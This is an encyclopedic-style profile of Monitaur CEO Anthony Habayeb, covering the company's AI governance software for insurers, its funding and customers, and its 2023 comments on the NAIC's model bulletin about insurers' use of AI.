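# Anthony Habayeb, co-founder and CEO of Monitaur: career, company and public work on AI governance in insurance

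## Education, early career and the founding of Monitaur, to 2020

Anthony Habayeb is an American technology executive who co-founded the Boston company Monitaur in 2019 and is its chief executive. Monitaur sells software that insurers and their suppliers use to document, test and monitor AI and other models. A model here is a simplified representation that turns input data into an output, such as the price of a car policy or the estimated cost of a claim, for use in a decision.

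Insurers relied on statistical models long before they could buy AI. Machine learning models, which find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer, are harder to check. Coverager's *MTech backs Monitaur* gives the example of a model that uses zip codes and may end up setting prices by race. This can happen even if the model was given no data on race, and the insurer is still responsible. In the United States, insurers answer to state regulators, who draft common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In its May 2021 funding announcement, Monitaur (2021) wrote that the NAIC was increasing its scrutiny of racial and gender bias in pricing and in underwriting, where an insurer decides whom to cover and on what terms.

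AI governance consists of the policies, assigned responsibilities, records and checks with which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. Assurance is evidence that a system does what is claimed for it, in a form that someone other than the builder can check. Habayeb said in an interview with Inside Analysis that "you achieve assurance through good governance." Both are harder to get for third-party AI, which an insurer buys or receives inside a supplier's product.

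Banks faced a version of this problem earlier. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on model risk management, the practice of listing, validating and monitoring models to limit losses from wrong or misused ones. Nearly a decade later banks were still struggling with it, according to *Machine Learning Assurance*, a white paper from Monitaur's first months in public.

### Education and jobs before 2019

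Habayeb's published biographies are short, and most of them probably come from him or Monitaur. None gives a date for any degree or job.

Only one of the sources covers Habayeb's education, an entry titled *Anthony Habayeb* on The Org, a website of company organisation charts. According to the entry, he earned a bachelor's degree in business management and marketing at Otterbein University in Ohio, then studied international business and finance at John Cabot University, an American university in Rome. It lists no degree from John Cabot, so his time there could have been either a semester abroad or a full course. The entry also wrongly describes Monitaur as a specialist in AI for customer service and education, and incorrectly states that the newspaper publisher GateHouse Media bought the job site Monster in 2010. The Otterbein degree may well be real, but it remains unconfirmed.

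A profile from about 2023 on Monitaur's website and *Anthony Habayeb*, InsureTech Connect's speaker biography for an October 2025 insurance conference, agree on Habayeb's employers. The Org gives a different list.

| | The Org | Monitaur | InsureTech Connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture | employer, no title | strategic consultant | strategic consulting |
| Yahoo | employer, no title | executive role | executive role |
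| Monster | Director of Development | executive role | executive role |
| GateHouse Media | General Manager | absent | absent |
| ThriveHive | Senior Vice President of Growth and Strategy | absent | absent |
| Gannett | absent | executive role | executive role |
| Advisory roles | Authess, Talla, Mentor Collective | Authess, Talla, Frase | AI companies, unnamed |

Habayeb probably worked first at the consulting firm Accenture, since both fuller biographies list it before his executive posts. Neither names a client or industry he advised there.

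Habayeb may have moved from Yahoo to Monster through HotJobs, Yahoo's recruitment site, but this is a guess. No biography places him at HotJobs, and none gives a title or a year for his Yahoo post. Monster bought HotJobs in 2010, the same year in which, according to a garbled sentence on The Org, GateHouse bought Monster. HotJobs also had a partnership with more than 700 newspapers, according to The Next Web's *All Articles By Dan Finnigan*, a biography of the executive who ran the site. A HotJobs manager would therefore have dealt regularly with publishers like GateHouse. If Habayeb was one, his jobs at Yahoo, Monster and GateHouse would form a single career in job advertising.

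The Monster title is also unclear, because "development" could mean new products or new business. Monster had 12.1 million members in October 2009, just behind its competitor Indeed, and by November 2014 it had lost at least 43 percent of its value, by EBSCO's account.

According to Wikipedia's *GateHouse Media*, GateHouse published 144 daily newspapers and several hundred local websites across 38 states, and its parent company acquired Gannett in 2019 and took the Gannett name. Someone who had worked for GateHouse before then could later use the more familiar name in a biography. This would explain why The Org lists GateHouse without Gannett, while the other two sources in the table list Gannett without GateHouse. Habayeb most likely held one post with the group, under its old name, although no source states this outright. It is unknown whether he ran a newspaper, a region or a digital business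 as general manager.

ThriveHive sold what it called guided marketing. In February 2019, when it announced the hiring of another executive, it had more than 10,000 customers, over 300 employees and annualized revenue above $80 million (TMCnet, 2019). The announcement does not mention Habayeb. Judging only by the title, a senior vice president of growth and strategy would normally look for new customers, products and partners.

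The titles do agree on the kind of career Habayeb had. On Wellfound, a jobs site for startups, Habayeb writes about growth, revenue and bringing products to market. *Monitaur*, a page in the investment directory Founder Lodge, has a first-person text, apparently copied from Habayeb's own profile, about years spent building new ventures inside large companies. Neither describes a job in programming, auditing or insurance, though the Founder Lodge text lists machine learning audit among Habayeb's specialties. Other people would bring programming and auditing experience to Monitaur, and the insurance knowledge came later.

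### Advisory work and motives

Before founding Monitaur, Habayeb also advised small AI companies. Monitaur and The Org both list Authess and Talla. Monitaur also lists Frase, and The Org also lists Mentor Collective, so Habayeb may have advised all four. These roles may also explain The Org's odd description of Monitaur. Talla sold AI for customer support and Authess made tools for assessing learners, so it looks as though somebody confused their businesses with Monitaur's.

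The founders say the idea for Monitaur came from the advisory work. Monitaur wrote in its launch post that Habayeb had seen fears about the trust and transparency of models slow their sale. Customers wanted to spend money on AI but held back because they could not see how to control it. On this view, governance is a way to get more AI into use, and a company selling it would help AI vendors as much as restrain them. Habayeb has continued to make this argument in public.

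Both company accounts date the interest to about 2016 but describe it a little differently. According to the launch post, all the founders had been preoccupied since 2016 with the need for assurance. In the 2023 profile, Habayeb recalled becoming "pretty obsessed" around that year with what AI could do to improve people's lives, and then starting to prepare a team. The second version seems more likely, since he was advising AI startups at the time. The concern about controls would then have come from the problems those startups ran into. No independent source confirms when either interest began.

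Habayeb also had a more personal motive, according to an article he wrote for the trade magazine Carrier Management in June 2023. He said he had been inspired by the idea that AI would "fundamentally change the fight against cancer" and had wanted to be part of that. He wrote this four years after the founding, but the company's early material gives it some support. The white paper opens with radiologists using models to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, and the launch post, which does not mention insurance, describes a heart monitor that triggers treatment.

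### The co-founders

Habayeb founded Monitaur with Andrew Clark, who became chief technology officer, and Michael Herman, who became lead engineer (Rumage, 2023, *Monitaur Raises $4.6M to Help Insurance Companies Use AI Responsibly*).

Clark brought the central idea. He had studied accounting, found it boring, and taught himself to program while working as an audit intern, he said in Talk Python to Me's *Monitoring and auditing machine learning* (2020). Auditors usually check a random sample of transactions. With a short program, Clark could search the accounts for problems such as invoices a company had paid twice, and work faster than colleagues who used Excel or specialist audit tools. He later worked as an IT auditor and internal audit data scientist at Astec Industries, according to the author's note in his *Machine Learning Audits in the ‘Big Data Age’*. He then built machine learning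 audit systems at the bank Capital One, according to *Dr. Andrew Clark*, his biography on The AI Fundamentalists, a podcast he co-hosts.

After Clark started using models to perform audits, he began to ask who was auditing the models. He answered in January 2018 with *The Machine Learning Audit* (Clark, 2018), which applied CRISP-DM, a procedure for data projects dating from the 1990s, to the auditor's job. The procedure runs from understanding the business problem through preparing data and building the model to putting it into use, and an auditor can ask for evidence at each step.

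ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, took up the article within the year. Its *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) credited Clark with having "pioneered" the framework and reported that no mature framework for auditing AI existed. However, Clark adapted CRISP-DM and did not invent it, and by Monitaur's own account Clark helped draft ISACA's guidance, so the praise was not independent. Still, Clark, now Habayeb's technical partner, was one of the few people who had published on the subject by then.

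Herman built the software. He had co-founded Real Python, a site that teaches the Python programming language, and founded TestDriven.io, another teaching site. Habayeb handled the commercial side and belonged to Boston's circle of AI startups, which mattered early on. Clark recalled that Monitaur's founders had met with Boston entrepreneurs and investors before applying to Techstars, a programme that coaches young companies for about three months and invests in them.

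Habayeb told SiliconANGLE that Monitaur came out of stealth in January 2020 (*Monitaur releases AI governance platform*, 2022). By spring it was in the Techstars Boston class. According to Clark, it was one of ten companies chosen from more than 2,000 applicants. The pandemic moved the programme online halfway through, and the founders presented to investors by video at the end of April. Techstars (2020) introduced the company as "Transparency and assurance software for AI" and tagged it for insurance and health care.

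### The first product

Monitaur first set out to sell a system for recording individual decisions so that a compliance officer or an auditor could review any of them later, a narrower product than full governance. Clark explained the need with the example of a customer who asks why a company turned them down six months ago. The company probably still has the application form, but it may no longer have the same version of the model, the code around it or the software libraries, and a small change in any of these can change the answer.

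The white paper describes four products: Record, Audit, Monitor and Assurance. Record was code that the customer attached to its model. For each decision, it stored the inputs, the output and the model version, and used published explanation methods to identify the inputs that most influenced the decision. It detected new versions by computing a fingerprint of the model file, which changes whenever the file does.

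Audit was a web application that let people without technical training look up a decision and run it again on the original version. They could also change an input, for example by lowering an applicant's income from $200,000 to $150,000, to see whether the outcome changed.

Monitor raised alerts when a model's results moved outside their normal range. For example, if a lender normally rejected 60 percent of applicants in some risk class and treated 50 to 75 percent as normal, a rise to 80 percent would trigger a warning. The software also checked the model's inputs in this way, because an unchanged model often goes wrong when its surroundings change. Assurance, the fourth product, consisted mainly of reports for export to an outside auditor.

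Re-running a decision proves that the record is faithful, but not that the decision was fair, since a biased model will repeat its bias exactly. To check for fairness, the customer had to rely on the bias alerts, which covered variables such as age, sex and race. These alerts only work where the company holds data on the variable. Monitaur warned in its own paper that zip codes and job titles can stand in for race or gender, and insisted that high-risk models need assurance from an objective third party. Software that a company buys to monitor its own models can supply evidence for that assurance, but an auditor or regulator still has to judge it.

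Clark already saw insurers as having this problem. On the podcast he described them as in the dark, because the law forbade them to discriminate but there was no full set of rules for machine learning. Regulators were comfortable with fixed rules, he said, and distrusted models that lacked them. The white paper has two fictional case studies, which Monitaur labelled as illustrations, and one is about this regulatory problem. In it, Pinnacle Insurance has an accurate model for approving life insurance applicants but cannot move it out of testing until Monitaur's records satisfy the state regulator. In the other, a hospital's compliance staff cannot check a model meant to reduce readmissions. Neither the white paper nor the launch post names a real customer.

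## Building Monitaur into an insurance software company, 2021 to 2026

### The turn to insurance

Monitaur began as a company for any industry that uses models to make serious decisions. In its launch post, it mentioned medical diagnosis, credit, mortgages and hiring. It called its field machine learning assurance. Monitaur later defined this, in comments to the US standards agency NIST, as a "controls-based process" that uses software and human oversight to show that a system works as expected.

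Monitaur made insurance a priority in May 2021, when it said it would spend its first announced funding round on technical and sales staff for insurance, which it called "a first mover industry" for its kind of product. One of the investors, MTech Capital, specialises in AI for insurance and financial services, and its partner Kevin McLoughlin praised Monitaur's early progress with insurers. So some insurers were probably interested before Monitaur settled on a strategy, although it named none of them.

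Monitaur's shift to insurance took about two more years. When it launched its product GovernML in April 2022, the announcement was aimed at enterprises in general and did not mention insurance. Habayeb used hiring as an example when he explained the product to SiliconANGLE. By March 2023 the company was describing its whole business in terms of insurance and had recruited two former state regulators as advisers, Jillian Froment of Ohio and Evan Daniels of Arizona.

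Habayeb explained the choice that month in an interview with Carrier Management (2023). He said insurance regulation in the United States is "decentralized and complex", which left room for software to connect new technology with consumer protection. An insurer that operates in many states may have to explain the same model in each of them. Habayeb also spoke with some feeling about how the industry helps people after a car accident or a death in the family.

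Monitaur's 2026 post *Visionary. Customer Favorite. Leader* gives a different reason. According to the post, the company chose insurers "on purpose" because they would buy early and had decades of experience with new kinds of risk. Monitaur would supply the knowledge of AI, and the insurers would teach it how a large company manages risk overall. Both explanations could be true, but the second was written with hindsight. The announcements from 2020 to 2022 seem more consistent with Monitaur gradually finding its best customers.

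### The four products of 2023

In March 2023 Monitaur listed four products: GovernML, RecordML, MonitorML and AuditML. GovernML was new and changed what the company sold, while the other three continued the Record, Monitor and Audit tools of 2020.

GovernML is a web application that stores an insurer's AI policies, the controls that put those policies into practice, and the evidence that staff have followed them. A control is a specific requirement, such as a bias test before launch. Customers could write their own controls or start from Monitaur's set, which drew on audit practice. Monitaur wrote at the launch that the application also separates duties so that the people who build a model do not approve it. Large companies usually give that approval to a second line of defence, a risk function independent of the teams it reviews.

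Habayeb told SiliconANGLE that people at $70 billion companies were still documenting models on paper. He told VentureBeat that a company should be able to say whether anyone checked the data for bias, whether the developers knew the ethics policy, whether the model had the right goal, and whether the lawyers signed off. "People are forgiving of mistakes; they are not forgiving of negligence," he said. By this reasoning, GovernML is useful even when a model goes wrong, because the company can show that it took care.

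In the launch announcement, Monitaur criticized discussions of AI risk for focusing too narrowly on explaining models, monitoring them and testing them for bias, which was largely what its own products had done until then. According to the 2026 post, other companies chased explanation and monitoring while Monitaur held to its founding vision. This account slightly overstates Monitaur's consistency. The 2020 white paper set out controls for a model's whole life, but most of the software it described was for models already in use.

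The following illustration takes one automated underwriting decision through all four products. The insurer, the applicant and the figures are fictional.

A life insurer wants to use a model to accept or decline online applicants. Before launch, its data scientists record the model in GovernML, along with its purpose and the controls it must meet. One control requires a test of whether zip codes are standing in for race, and another requires legal approval. The data scientists upload their test results, and a risk manager outside the team accepts them. The lawyers haven't approved the model yet, so the risk manager delays the launch until they do.

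On March 3, a 45-year-old applies for $300,000 of coverage, and version 2.1 of the model declines the application. RecordML logs the decision and the input that influenced it most, a prescription history listing nine drugs.

That week MonitorML sends an alert because the model has declined 31 percent of applicants, above the insurer's limit of 24 percent. The data scientists find that the model has not changed, but the company supplying prescription data has begun counting every refill as a new drug.

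A compliance officer then looks up the applicant in AuditML. The officer reruns version 2.1 of the model on the original data and gets the same refusal, but the model accepts the applicant when the number of drugs is corrected to three. The officer passes the case to a human underwriter and searches for other applicants with the same problem. The risk manager adds a control to GovernML that requires data suppliers to give notice before they change a format.

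If the supplier had miscounted only a few people's prescriptions, the share of refusals would have stayed below the alert's threshold, and the applicant would have had to complain. GovernML is limited in a similar way, because it can prove that a lawyer approved the model but not that the lawyer was right.

### The product in 2026

Monitaur now presents its software in three stages called Define, Manage and Automate, according to the OECD's *Monitaur AI Governance Platform*, a catalogue entry in the company's own words. Define is largely expert help, with policy templates, workshops and training. Manage covers the work that GovernML did. It includes an inventory of a company's AI and a library of 33 controls for high-risk models, according to Monitaur's *AI Governance Platform*.

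Monitaur has matched these controls to several sets of rules, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's voluntary framework, so a company can collect evidence once and use it for each of them. In August 2025 Monitaur added a guided risk assessment and a feature for mapping evidence to controls (Monitaur, 2025). The software can also draw evidence from tools that developers already use, such as GitHub and Jira.

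Automate contains the technical checks. Automate Record logs decisions and monitors models for bias and drift, a gradual change in a model's data or results. It combines much of the old RecordML and MonitorML. FlightSim tests a model before launch by running it on artificial cases, then gives it letter grades and recommends fixes. Monitaur compares this to a penetration test, in which a company hires people to attack its computer systems. The value of a grade depends on how closely the artificial cases resemble real applicants.

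Monitaur says Automate can supply the evidence for nearly 40 percent of the required controls. If that refers to the library of 33, Automate covers about 13 controls, and people still have to provide the evidence for the other 20. The figure seems believable, since software can measure drift but people have to judge whether a model has a proper business purpose.

Monitaur lists Govern, the current name for its policy and evidence product, at $500,000 on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's shop for business software. At anything near that price, the product is for large companies. Monitaur sells Automate separately, and buyers can ask for custom terms, so customers may pay quite different amounts.

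In September 2025, Monitaur introduced a tool for overseeing vendors' AI. It keeps vendors' systems in one inventory, connects to a company's existing vendor checks, and includes controls that Monitaur has already matched to widely used models, including GPT and Claude. An insurer buying a claims assistant built on Claude would therefore have some of the paperwork done, but would still have to assess the assistant itself and how it planned to use it.

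Habayeb said at the launch that companies should govern an AI system according to its risk, whether they built it or bought it. He has also argued this before regulators. Monitaur said the tool would help customers monitor vendors' models "in real time". But how much an insurer can monitor depends on what the vendor lets it see, and Monitaur did not explain in the announcement how the tool would overcome that limit.

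The supplier tool also covers generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions towards a goal. In the 2026 post, Monitaur calls generative AI "just a modeling type" and agentic AI a system, and says it governs both in the same way as older models. This is convenient for Monitaur because it already has a library of controls. But an agent can be harder to check than an underwriting model, because it may take many steps before anyone sees a result, and a log of inputs and final outputs would not record those steps.

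Monitaur also sees a market in banking. It wrote on its blog that SR 26-2, guidance issued for US banks in 2026, leaves generative and agentic AI outside the scope of model risk management, and it offered its controls and FlightSim to fill the gap.

### Funding

Monitaur has announced three funding rounds, which add up to $13.2 million.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other named investors | Stated purpose |
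|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | $2.6 million | none named | Techstars, MTech Capital, Hub Angels | hiring for insurance; product development |
| March 2023 | $4.6 million | Cultivation Capital | Rockmont Partners, Presidio Ventures, Plug and Play, Studio VC | product development; hiring |
| May 2024 (Series A) | $6 million | Cultivation Capital | Rockmont Partners, Defy VC, Techstars, Studio VC | faster growth; hiring |

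The Series A, a startup's first large round from venture investors, is the best documented. The amount, lead and investors also appear in WilmerHale's *Monitaur, a Leading Model Governance Platform for Highly-Regulated Industries, Raises $6M* (2024), a notice from the law firm that advised Monitaur on the deal. John True, a partner at Cultivation, had joined Monitaur's board with the 2023 round. Cultivation's decision to lead again suggests that it liked what it had seen of the company as an insider, though a new lead investor would have been stronger evidence of outside demand. Defy says it met Habayeb through Brian Shin, one of its startup scouts.

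Investment databases give different totals for Monitaur's funding. Coverager and ZoomInfo's *How Much Did Monitaur Raise?* both give $13.2 million, but Coverager counts four rounds and ZoomInfo counts three. Startup Intros' *Series A funding round for Monitaur raising $6M in May 2024* gives the highest figure, $18.2 million over four rounds, but no announcement accounts for the additional $5 million. VCBacked gives $6 million, apparently counting only the Series A.

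The fourth round may be a small early investment, perhaps from Techstars in 2020. Habayeb told SiliconANGLE in April 2022 that Monitaur had raised $3 million, $400,000 more than its 2021 round. The early investment could explain the difference, or he may have rounded up.

Monitaur's list of announcements, *Press*, shows no funding after May 2024 and no sale of the company, and Coverager still listed the business as active in 2026. Habayeb was still chief executive in September 2026, according to AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). Monitaur remains small, with 20 to 50 employees by the count attached to its press releases.

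### Customers, partners and growth

Monitaur sells to carriers, the insurance companies that issue policies and bear the risk, and to firms that supply carriers with AI. Its best-documented customer is a supplier, CAPE Analytics. In the March 2023 announcement, CAPE's general counsel, Susan Bow, said Monitaur's knowledge of insurance and its regulation was "a key driver" of the decision to buy. CAPE wanted a system it could use to answer its clients' questions about regulation. Another supplier, Nayya, appeared alongside CAPE in the Series A announcement.

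Monitaur's best-known customer is the carrier Progressive, which Monitaur named in May 2024. Notes for an interview with Habayeb on The Insurtech Leadership Podcast call Progressive an early adopter. Monitaur's press notice *Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Anthony Habayeb Available* lists Progressive and a second carrier, Unum. Its sales page *The AI governance platform built for regulated industries* shows the logos of the insurers Clearcover and Hippo, among others. These names all come from Monitaur or from publicity for Habayeb. They make it likely that the carriers bought something, but a carrier could be using the software for one model or for hundreds.

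Monitaur's partnerships are looser. The accounting and consulting firm PwC Germany formed an alliance with Monitaur in September 2022 to help companies comply with European AI rules. Guidewire, which makes software for property and casualty insurers, had admitted Monitaur to its Insurtech Vanguards programme by March 2023. The programme gives selected startups access to Guidewire's network, so membership is a form of recognition and does not mean Guidewire bought or tested Monitaur's product.

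Monitaur's boldest claim about its business is "more than 6x growth across revenue, customers, and product utilization in 2023". The company gave no starting figures, so the customer growth could mean a rise from two to thirteen or from twenty to 130. Carrier Management (2024) reported the Series A largely in the announcement's own words but omitted the growth claim.

The success stories on Monitaur's home page have the same weakness. In one, an unnamed Fortune 200 company increased its AI projects eightfold in six months, but Monitaur again gives no starting number. Monitaur presents the increase as a benefit of good governance, which fits Habayeb's old argument that controls make companies readier to use AI. But a large company might have expanded its AI projects that quickly anyway.

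### Analysts' ratings

The research firm Forrester assessed ten sellers of AI governance software in the third quarter of 2025. It rated Monitaur a "Strong Performer", the tier below "Leader", and a "Customer Favorite", a label based on customers' feedback. Forrester gave Monitaur the highest possible scores for vision, flexible and transparent pricing, and what it calls AI accelerators. It also noted the company's focus on insurance.

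Two competitors, IBM and Credo AI, ranked higher, as Leaders. Credo AI received top scores in twelve criteria. Monitaur's claim to be the only "Visionary, Customer Favorite, Leader" combines labels from three firms. Gartner called it a Visionary in 2026, and the Leader label comes from Chartis Research.

The Forrester result is still the best outside evidence that customers like the product, because Forrester compared Monitaur with its competitors and chose the tier itself. The result supports describing Monitaur as a small specialist with satisfied customers that competes with larger companies, which is more modest than the company's own description.

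The field is small. Monitaur's 2026 post quotes a Gartner forecast that the market will grow 67.5 percent a year from $65 million in 2024, and gives the 2030 total as "$1,434 billion". Growth at that rate would produce about $1.4 billion, a thousandth of the printed figure.

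## Work with insurance regulators, 2020 to 2026

The best evidence of what Habayeb has asked regulators to do is a four-page letter about a draft bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which he and Clark sent to the NAIC on 5 September 2023. They wrote that since 2020 Monitaur had presented to the NAIC, state insurance departments and trade associations on AI risks and governance, but gave no dates for individual presentations.

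### The draft bulletin

The NAIC calls this kind of text a model bulletin, a template that each state's insurance department may choose to issue. In the draft of 17 July 2023, the NAIC reminded insurers that existing laws, such as the ban on unfairly discriminatory rates, apply whatever tools they use. The draft also described how regulators expected insurers to manage AI, but it did not create new law.

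The NAIC encouraged every insurer to write a programme for its use of AI, from marketing to claims. The programme would set out who was responsible for AI, what checks a system had to pass at each stage of its life, and how internal auditors would review the work. Insurers would also vet their AI suppliers. During an investigation, regulators could ask for the programme, a list of the insurer's models and the test results.

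The drafters said they relied heavily on governance because reliable demographic data on consumers is scarce, which makes it hard for insurers and regulators to test directly whether a system discriminates. Good controls would have to partly substitute for such tests. Monitaur and the consumer advocates who commented on the draft both disputed this reasoning, though they wanted different things.

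### Monitaur's proposals

Habayeb and Clark liked the draft. Most of the changes they suggested would have brought it closer to banks' model risk management. They also asked regulators to give insurers reasonable time, since formal model risk management was new to the industry.

They thought the NAIC should use the word "commensurate" more, meaning that a company should collect more evidence about riskier models and validate them more often. They contrasted a model that automates underwriting, which can leave a family without life insurance if it is faulty, with a supplier's AI grammar tool, whose mistakes result in an awkward email.

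The letter left open whether regulators should set the risk levels, as the EU does in its AI Act, or let companies assess their own. The choice matters because an insurer that underrates a model's risk is then allowed to check the model less.

Habayeb and Clark added that a model can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. For example, a claims adjuster who sees forty of a model's estimates a day may accept nearly all of them. The warning was still relevant in August 2026, when Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told regulators that insurers' most consistent answer to questions about governance was that a human is in the loop, according to the minutes (NAIC, 2026).

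The letter also asked the NAIC to define "model", using the definition in Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56. The standard describes a model as a simplified representation of real-world relationships, with one part that takes in data and assumptions, one that processes them, and one that turns the output into useful business information. Insurers' actuaries already knew this definition, which is broad enough to include a pricing formula in a spreadsheet.

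Other commenters wanted to narrow the bulletin. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) questioned whether it should cover predictive models, and said that cataloguing every algorithm in a modern insurer would be "a herculean task". The Insured Retirement Institute suggested separate standards for models trained on labelled data and for tools like ChatGPT. Monitaur wanted one broad category, with effort adjusted for risk. That would address part of NAMIC's complaint, but an insurer would still have to list all its models before deciding which ones needed less effort.

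### Testing for bias

Habayeb and Clark agreed that insurers often lack the data to evaluate bias, but said that accepted statistical methods exist anyway, without naming any. One common method estimates a person's likely race from their surname and neighbourhood, then compares results across the estimated groups. It often misclassifies individuals but can still reveal a large gap between groups.

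They wanted regulators to expect such tests of every insurer, even though insurance law had not settled which biases are unfair. Suppose a model accepts 80 of 100 applicants from one group and 60 of 100 from another. The test shows a gap of 20 percentage points. An insurer might answer that the second group has more expensive claims, which has traditionally been a good defence. A critic might reply that the model is using zip codes as a substitute for race. The test cannot settle whether the gap is unfair, but without it nobody would know the gap existed.

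Five of the NAIC Consumer Representatives, who speak for policyholders at the association, wanted regulators to go further. They said the draft retreated from principles the NAIC had adopted in 2020, which called on insurers to avoid "proxy discrimination against protected classes". They also objected to the passage on scarce data because it implied that regulators would not test models themselves. They believed governance and internal audits should supplement testing by regulators, not replace it.

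This is a good objection to relying on governance alone, and Monitaur's proposal only partly answers it, because the insurer would choose the method, run the tests and keep the results until a regulator asked for them. The consumer representatives wanted to protect the regulator's power to run its own tests.

### Independent reviewers and usable records

The draft suggested that a committee drawn from across the company could oversee AI. Habayeb and Clark wrote that such committees were not proving very successful or easy to scale, but offered no evidence. They preferred an independent second line of defence. Its staff would include people with actuarial and data science backgrounds, and the company would pay them well and reward them for finding problems. Committees could still help to write policy.

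They reason that a committee may include people who built the model or need it to meet a sales target, and that its members all have other jobs. A second line has fewer reasons to approve a model, but it costs more, and a small insurer with three data scientists would struggle to staff one. The letter gave such a company no guidance beyond the general principle that effort should match risk.

Habayeb and Clark proposed that an insurer's records should allow a competent, independent outsider to understand what went into an AI system and how it produced its output. An insurer that kept every file but lost track of which version of a model had declined an applicant would not meet this standard.

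The InsurTech Coalition, a group of technology-based insurers, objected to this whole approach. It said regulators should look at how models affect consumers and ask for less documentation of how companies build them. For instance, it saw little connection between protecting consumers and recording the qualifications of key staff. The coalition also opposed routine examinations of AI, which it called a "regulatory double standard" because regulators did not treat human decisions with the same suspicion.

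The coalition was right that documents do not make a decision fair. But results in insurance can take years to appear, and a regulator who finds a bad one needs records to trace its cause. The coalition listed a contact at Clearcover, an insurer whose logo Monitaur now displays on its sales page, so apparently a company can dislike these rules and still buy software to help it follow them.

### The same rules for bought and built AI

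Habayeb and Clark's most ambitious proposal was to remove or simplify the draft's separate section on third-party AI. An insurer would have one programme and apply the same controls, according to risk, to systems it built and systems it bought. An applicant declined by a bad model suffers the same harm either way. Two years later Monitaur launched its tool for overseeing suppliers' AI, based on the same principle.

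The coalition called the draft's expectations about suppliers unrealistic. Its members were small, and it doubted that even a large insurer could tell Amazon or Alphabet how to govern AI, especially if each state wanted something different.

Habayeb and Clark answered with the example of banking. They wrote that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, "and their SR 11-7 guidance" required banks to manage suppliers' models as they managed their own. Suppliers then had to prove they had good governance to win banks' business.

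The letter gets some of this wrong. SR 11-7 is the Federal Reserve's number for guidance that it and the OCC issued together in 2011. "Requires" is too strong because this is guidance, not law, although banks take it seriously and examiners can criticise a bank for managing its models badly. The guidance does tell banks to apply the same principles to suppliers' models, but it also says the process may have to differ because suppliers keep some details secret, which is close to the coalition's point.

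Banks also deal with a few federal supervisors, while an insurer may answer to dozens of state departments. Monitaur's own white paper acknowledged that banks had struggled with the guidance. New federal guidance, SR 26-2, appears to have replaced SR 11-7 in 2026. SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI, so banking is now a weaker precedent for the systems insurers are most likely to buy from a large technology company.

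The analogy works better for specialist suppliers, which depend on insurers and have to listen to them, than for Amazon, which does not have to. CAPE Analytics bought Monitaur's software partly to answer its insurance clients' questions about regulation, which is the effect Habayeb and Clark described.

The consumer representatives proposed a blunter solution, in which regulators would forbid insurers from using any model or data that the insurers refused to hand over for inspection, and hold them responsible for their suppliers' violations. Insurers would then have to work out their own terms with suppliers. This would be easier to enforce than a list of contract terms, but it could cut insurers off from useful products whose makers refused to cooperate.

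### What the NAIC adopted

The NAIC (2023) adopted the bulletin on 4 December 2023. The table compares it with the letter.

| Monitaur's proposal | Final bulletin | Related requests from others |
|---|---|---|
| Match effort to risk | Expanded, with potential harm to consumers as a measure | NAMIC |
| Add the actuarial definition of "model" | Not added; "predictive model" defined instead | none known |
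| Remove or redefine "algorithm" | Redefined | NAMIC, InsurTech Coalition |
| Expect statistical bias tests | Testing for bias encouraged | Consumer representatives, on testing by regulators |
| Name the stages of an AI system's life | Named | Missouri's insurance department |
| Prefer an independent second line to a committee | Committees kept as an example; independent lines of defence also listed, as in the draft | none known |
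| Keep records an outsider could follow | Only "data and record retention" | Consumer representatives, on how long to keep records |
| Look for "performance issues, outliers" as well as errors | Added | none known |
| Remove or simplify the third-party section | Separate section kept | none known |

The letter's most likely effect on the final text was the addition of "performance issues, outliers". In the draft, the NAIC had asked how insurers detect "errors or unfair discrimination". Habayeb and Clark proposed adding "performance issues" and "outliers", which appear in the same order in the final text. Another commenter could have suggested the same words, but Monitaur probably deserves credit for this small change. The NAIC did not accept their proposal to replace "unfair discrimination" with the broader "Biases". It also deleted the draft's definition of bias, which Monitaur had praised.

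Monitaur has a weaker claim to credit for the new definition of "algorithm". The final wording closely follows a NIST glossary, and the coalition had recommended using NIST's definitions. For the stages of a system's life, Monitaur had proposed the steps of CRISP-DM, the procedure Clark had applied to auditing in 2018. Those steps end when a model goes into use. The NAIC's list is better because it continues through monitoring, updating and retirement.

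The consumer representatives arguably got more. The NAIC removed the passage on scarce data and added notice to consumers that AI is in use. It also changed its advice on written programmes from "encouraged" to "expected", although the representatives had wanted "required". Insurers won some flexibility. They should seek audit rights or audit reports from suppliers only "where appropriate and available", and they may show compliance with the law by means other than those in the bulletin.

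The bulletin supports Monitaur's general approach, but the NAIC had adopted most of that approach before the letter arrived. The bulletin left out the stricter parts of the letter, on bias tests, independent review and records.

### Regulatory ties and commercial interest

In March 2023 Monitaur announced that Habayeb had joined the board of the IRES Foundation, which promotes education among insurance regulators and teaches companies about state regulation. In the same announcement, Monitaur introduced Evan Daniels as an adviser. Daniels had recently been director of Arizona's insurance department and co-vice chair of the NAIC's innovation and technology committee, which later received Monitaur's letter.

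Daniels could tell Monitaur how regulators think and what they would probably ask for next. Companies often hire former officials for this knowledge, which gives them an advantage over members of the public who comment on the same rules. Only Habayeb and Clark signed the letter, and nothing indicates that Daniels helped write it or lobbied former colleagues.

An undated profile on the NOLHGA website describes Habayeb as an IRES Foundation director and a frequent contributor to the NAIC, though he may have left the board since. NOLHGA is the national body for the state associations that protect policyholders when a life or health insurer fails. The profile lists no position for him there, and he may only have spoken at a NOLHGA event.

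Monitaur has a commercial interest in rules like these, because insurers that must list their models, record their tests and check their suppliers have a reason to buy its software, which does all three. The proposal on third-party AI would also give suppliers a reason to become customers. Habayeb and Clark described Monitaur's business in the letter, so regulators could take this interest into account.

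Monitaur's commercial interest does not make the proposals wrong. The consumer representatives had no software to sell, and they wanted stricter rules on several points. Matching effort to risk would also spare insurers heavy spending on harmless tools, which is not the best outcome for a company that sells governance software. The letter's weakest claims are the ones it made without evidence, and they also help Monitaur's business. They include its claims about the failure of committees and the effect of banking guidance on suppliers.

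### The NAIC's evaluation tool

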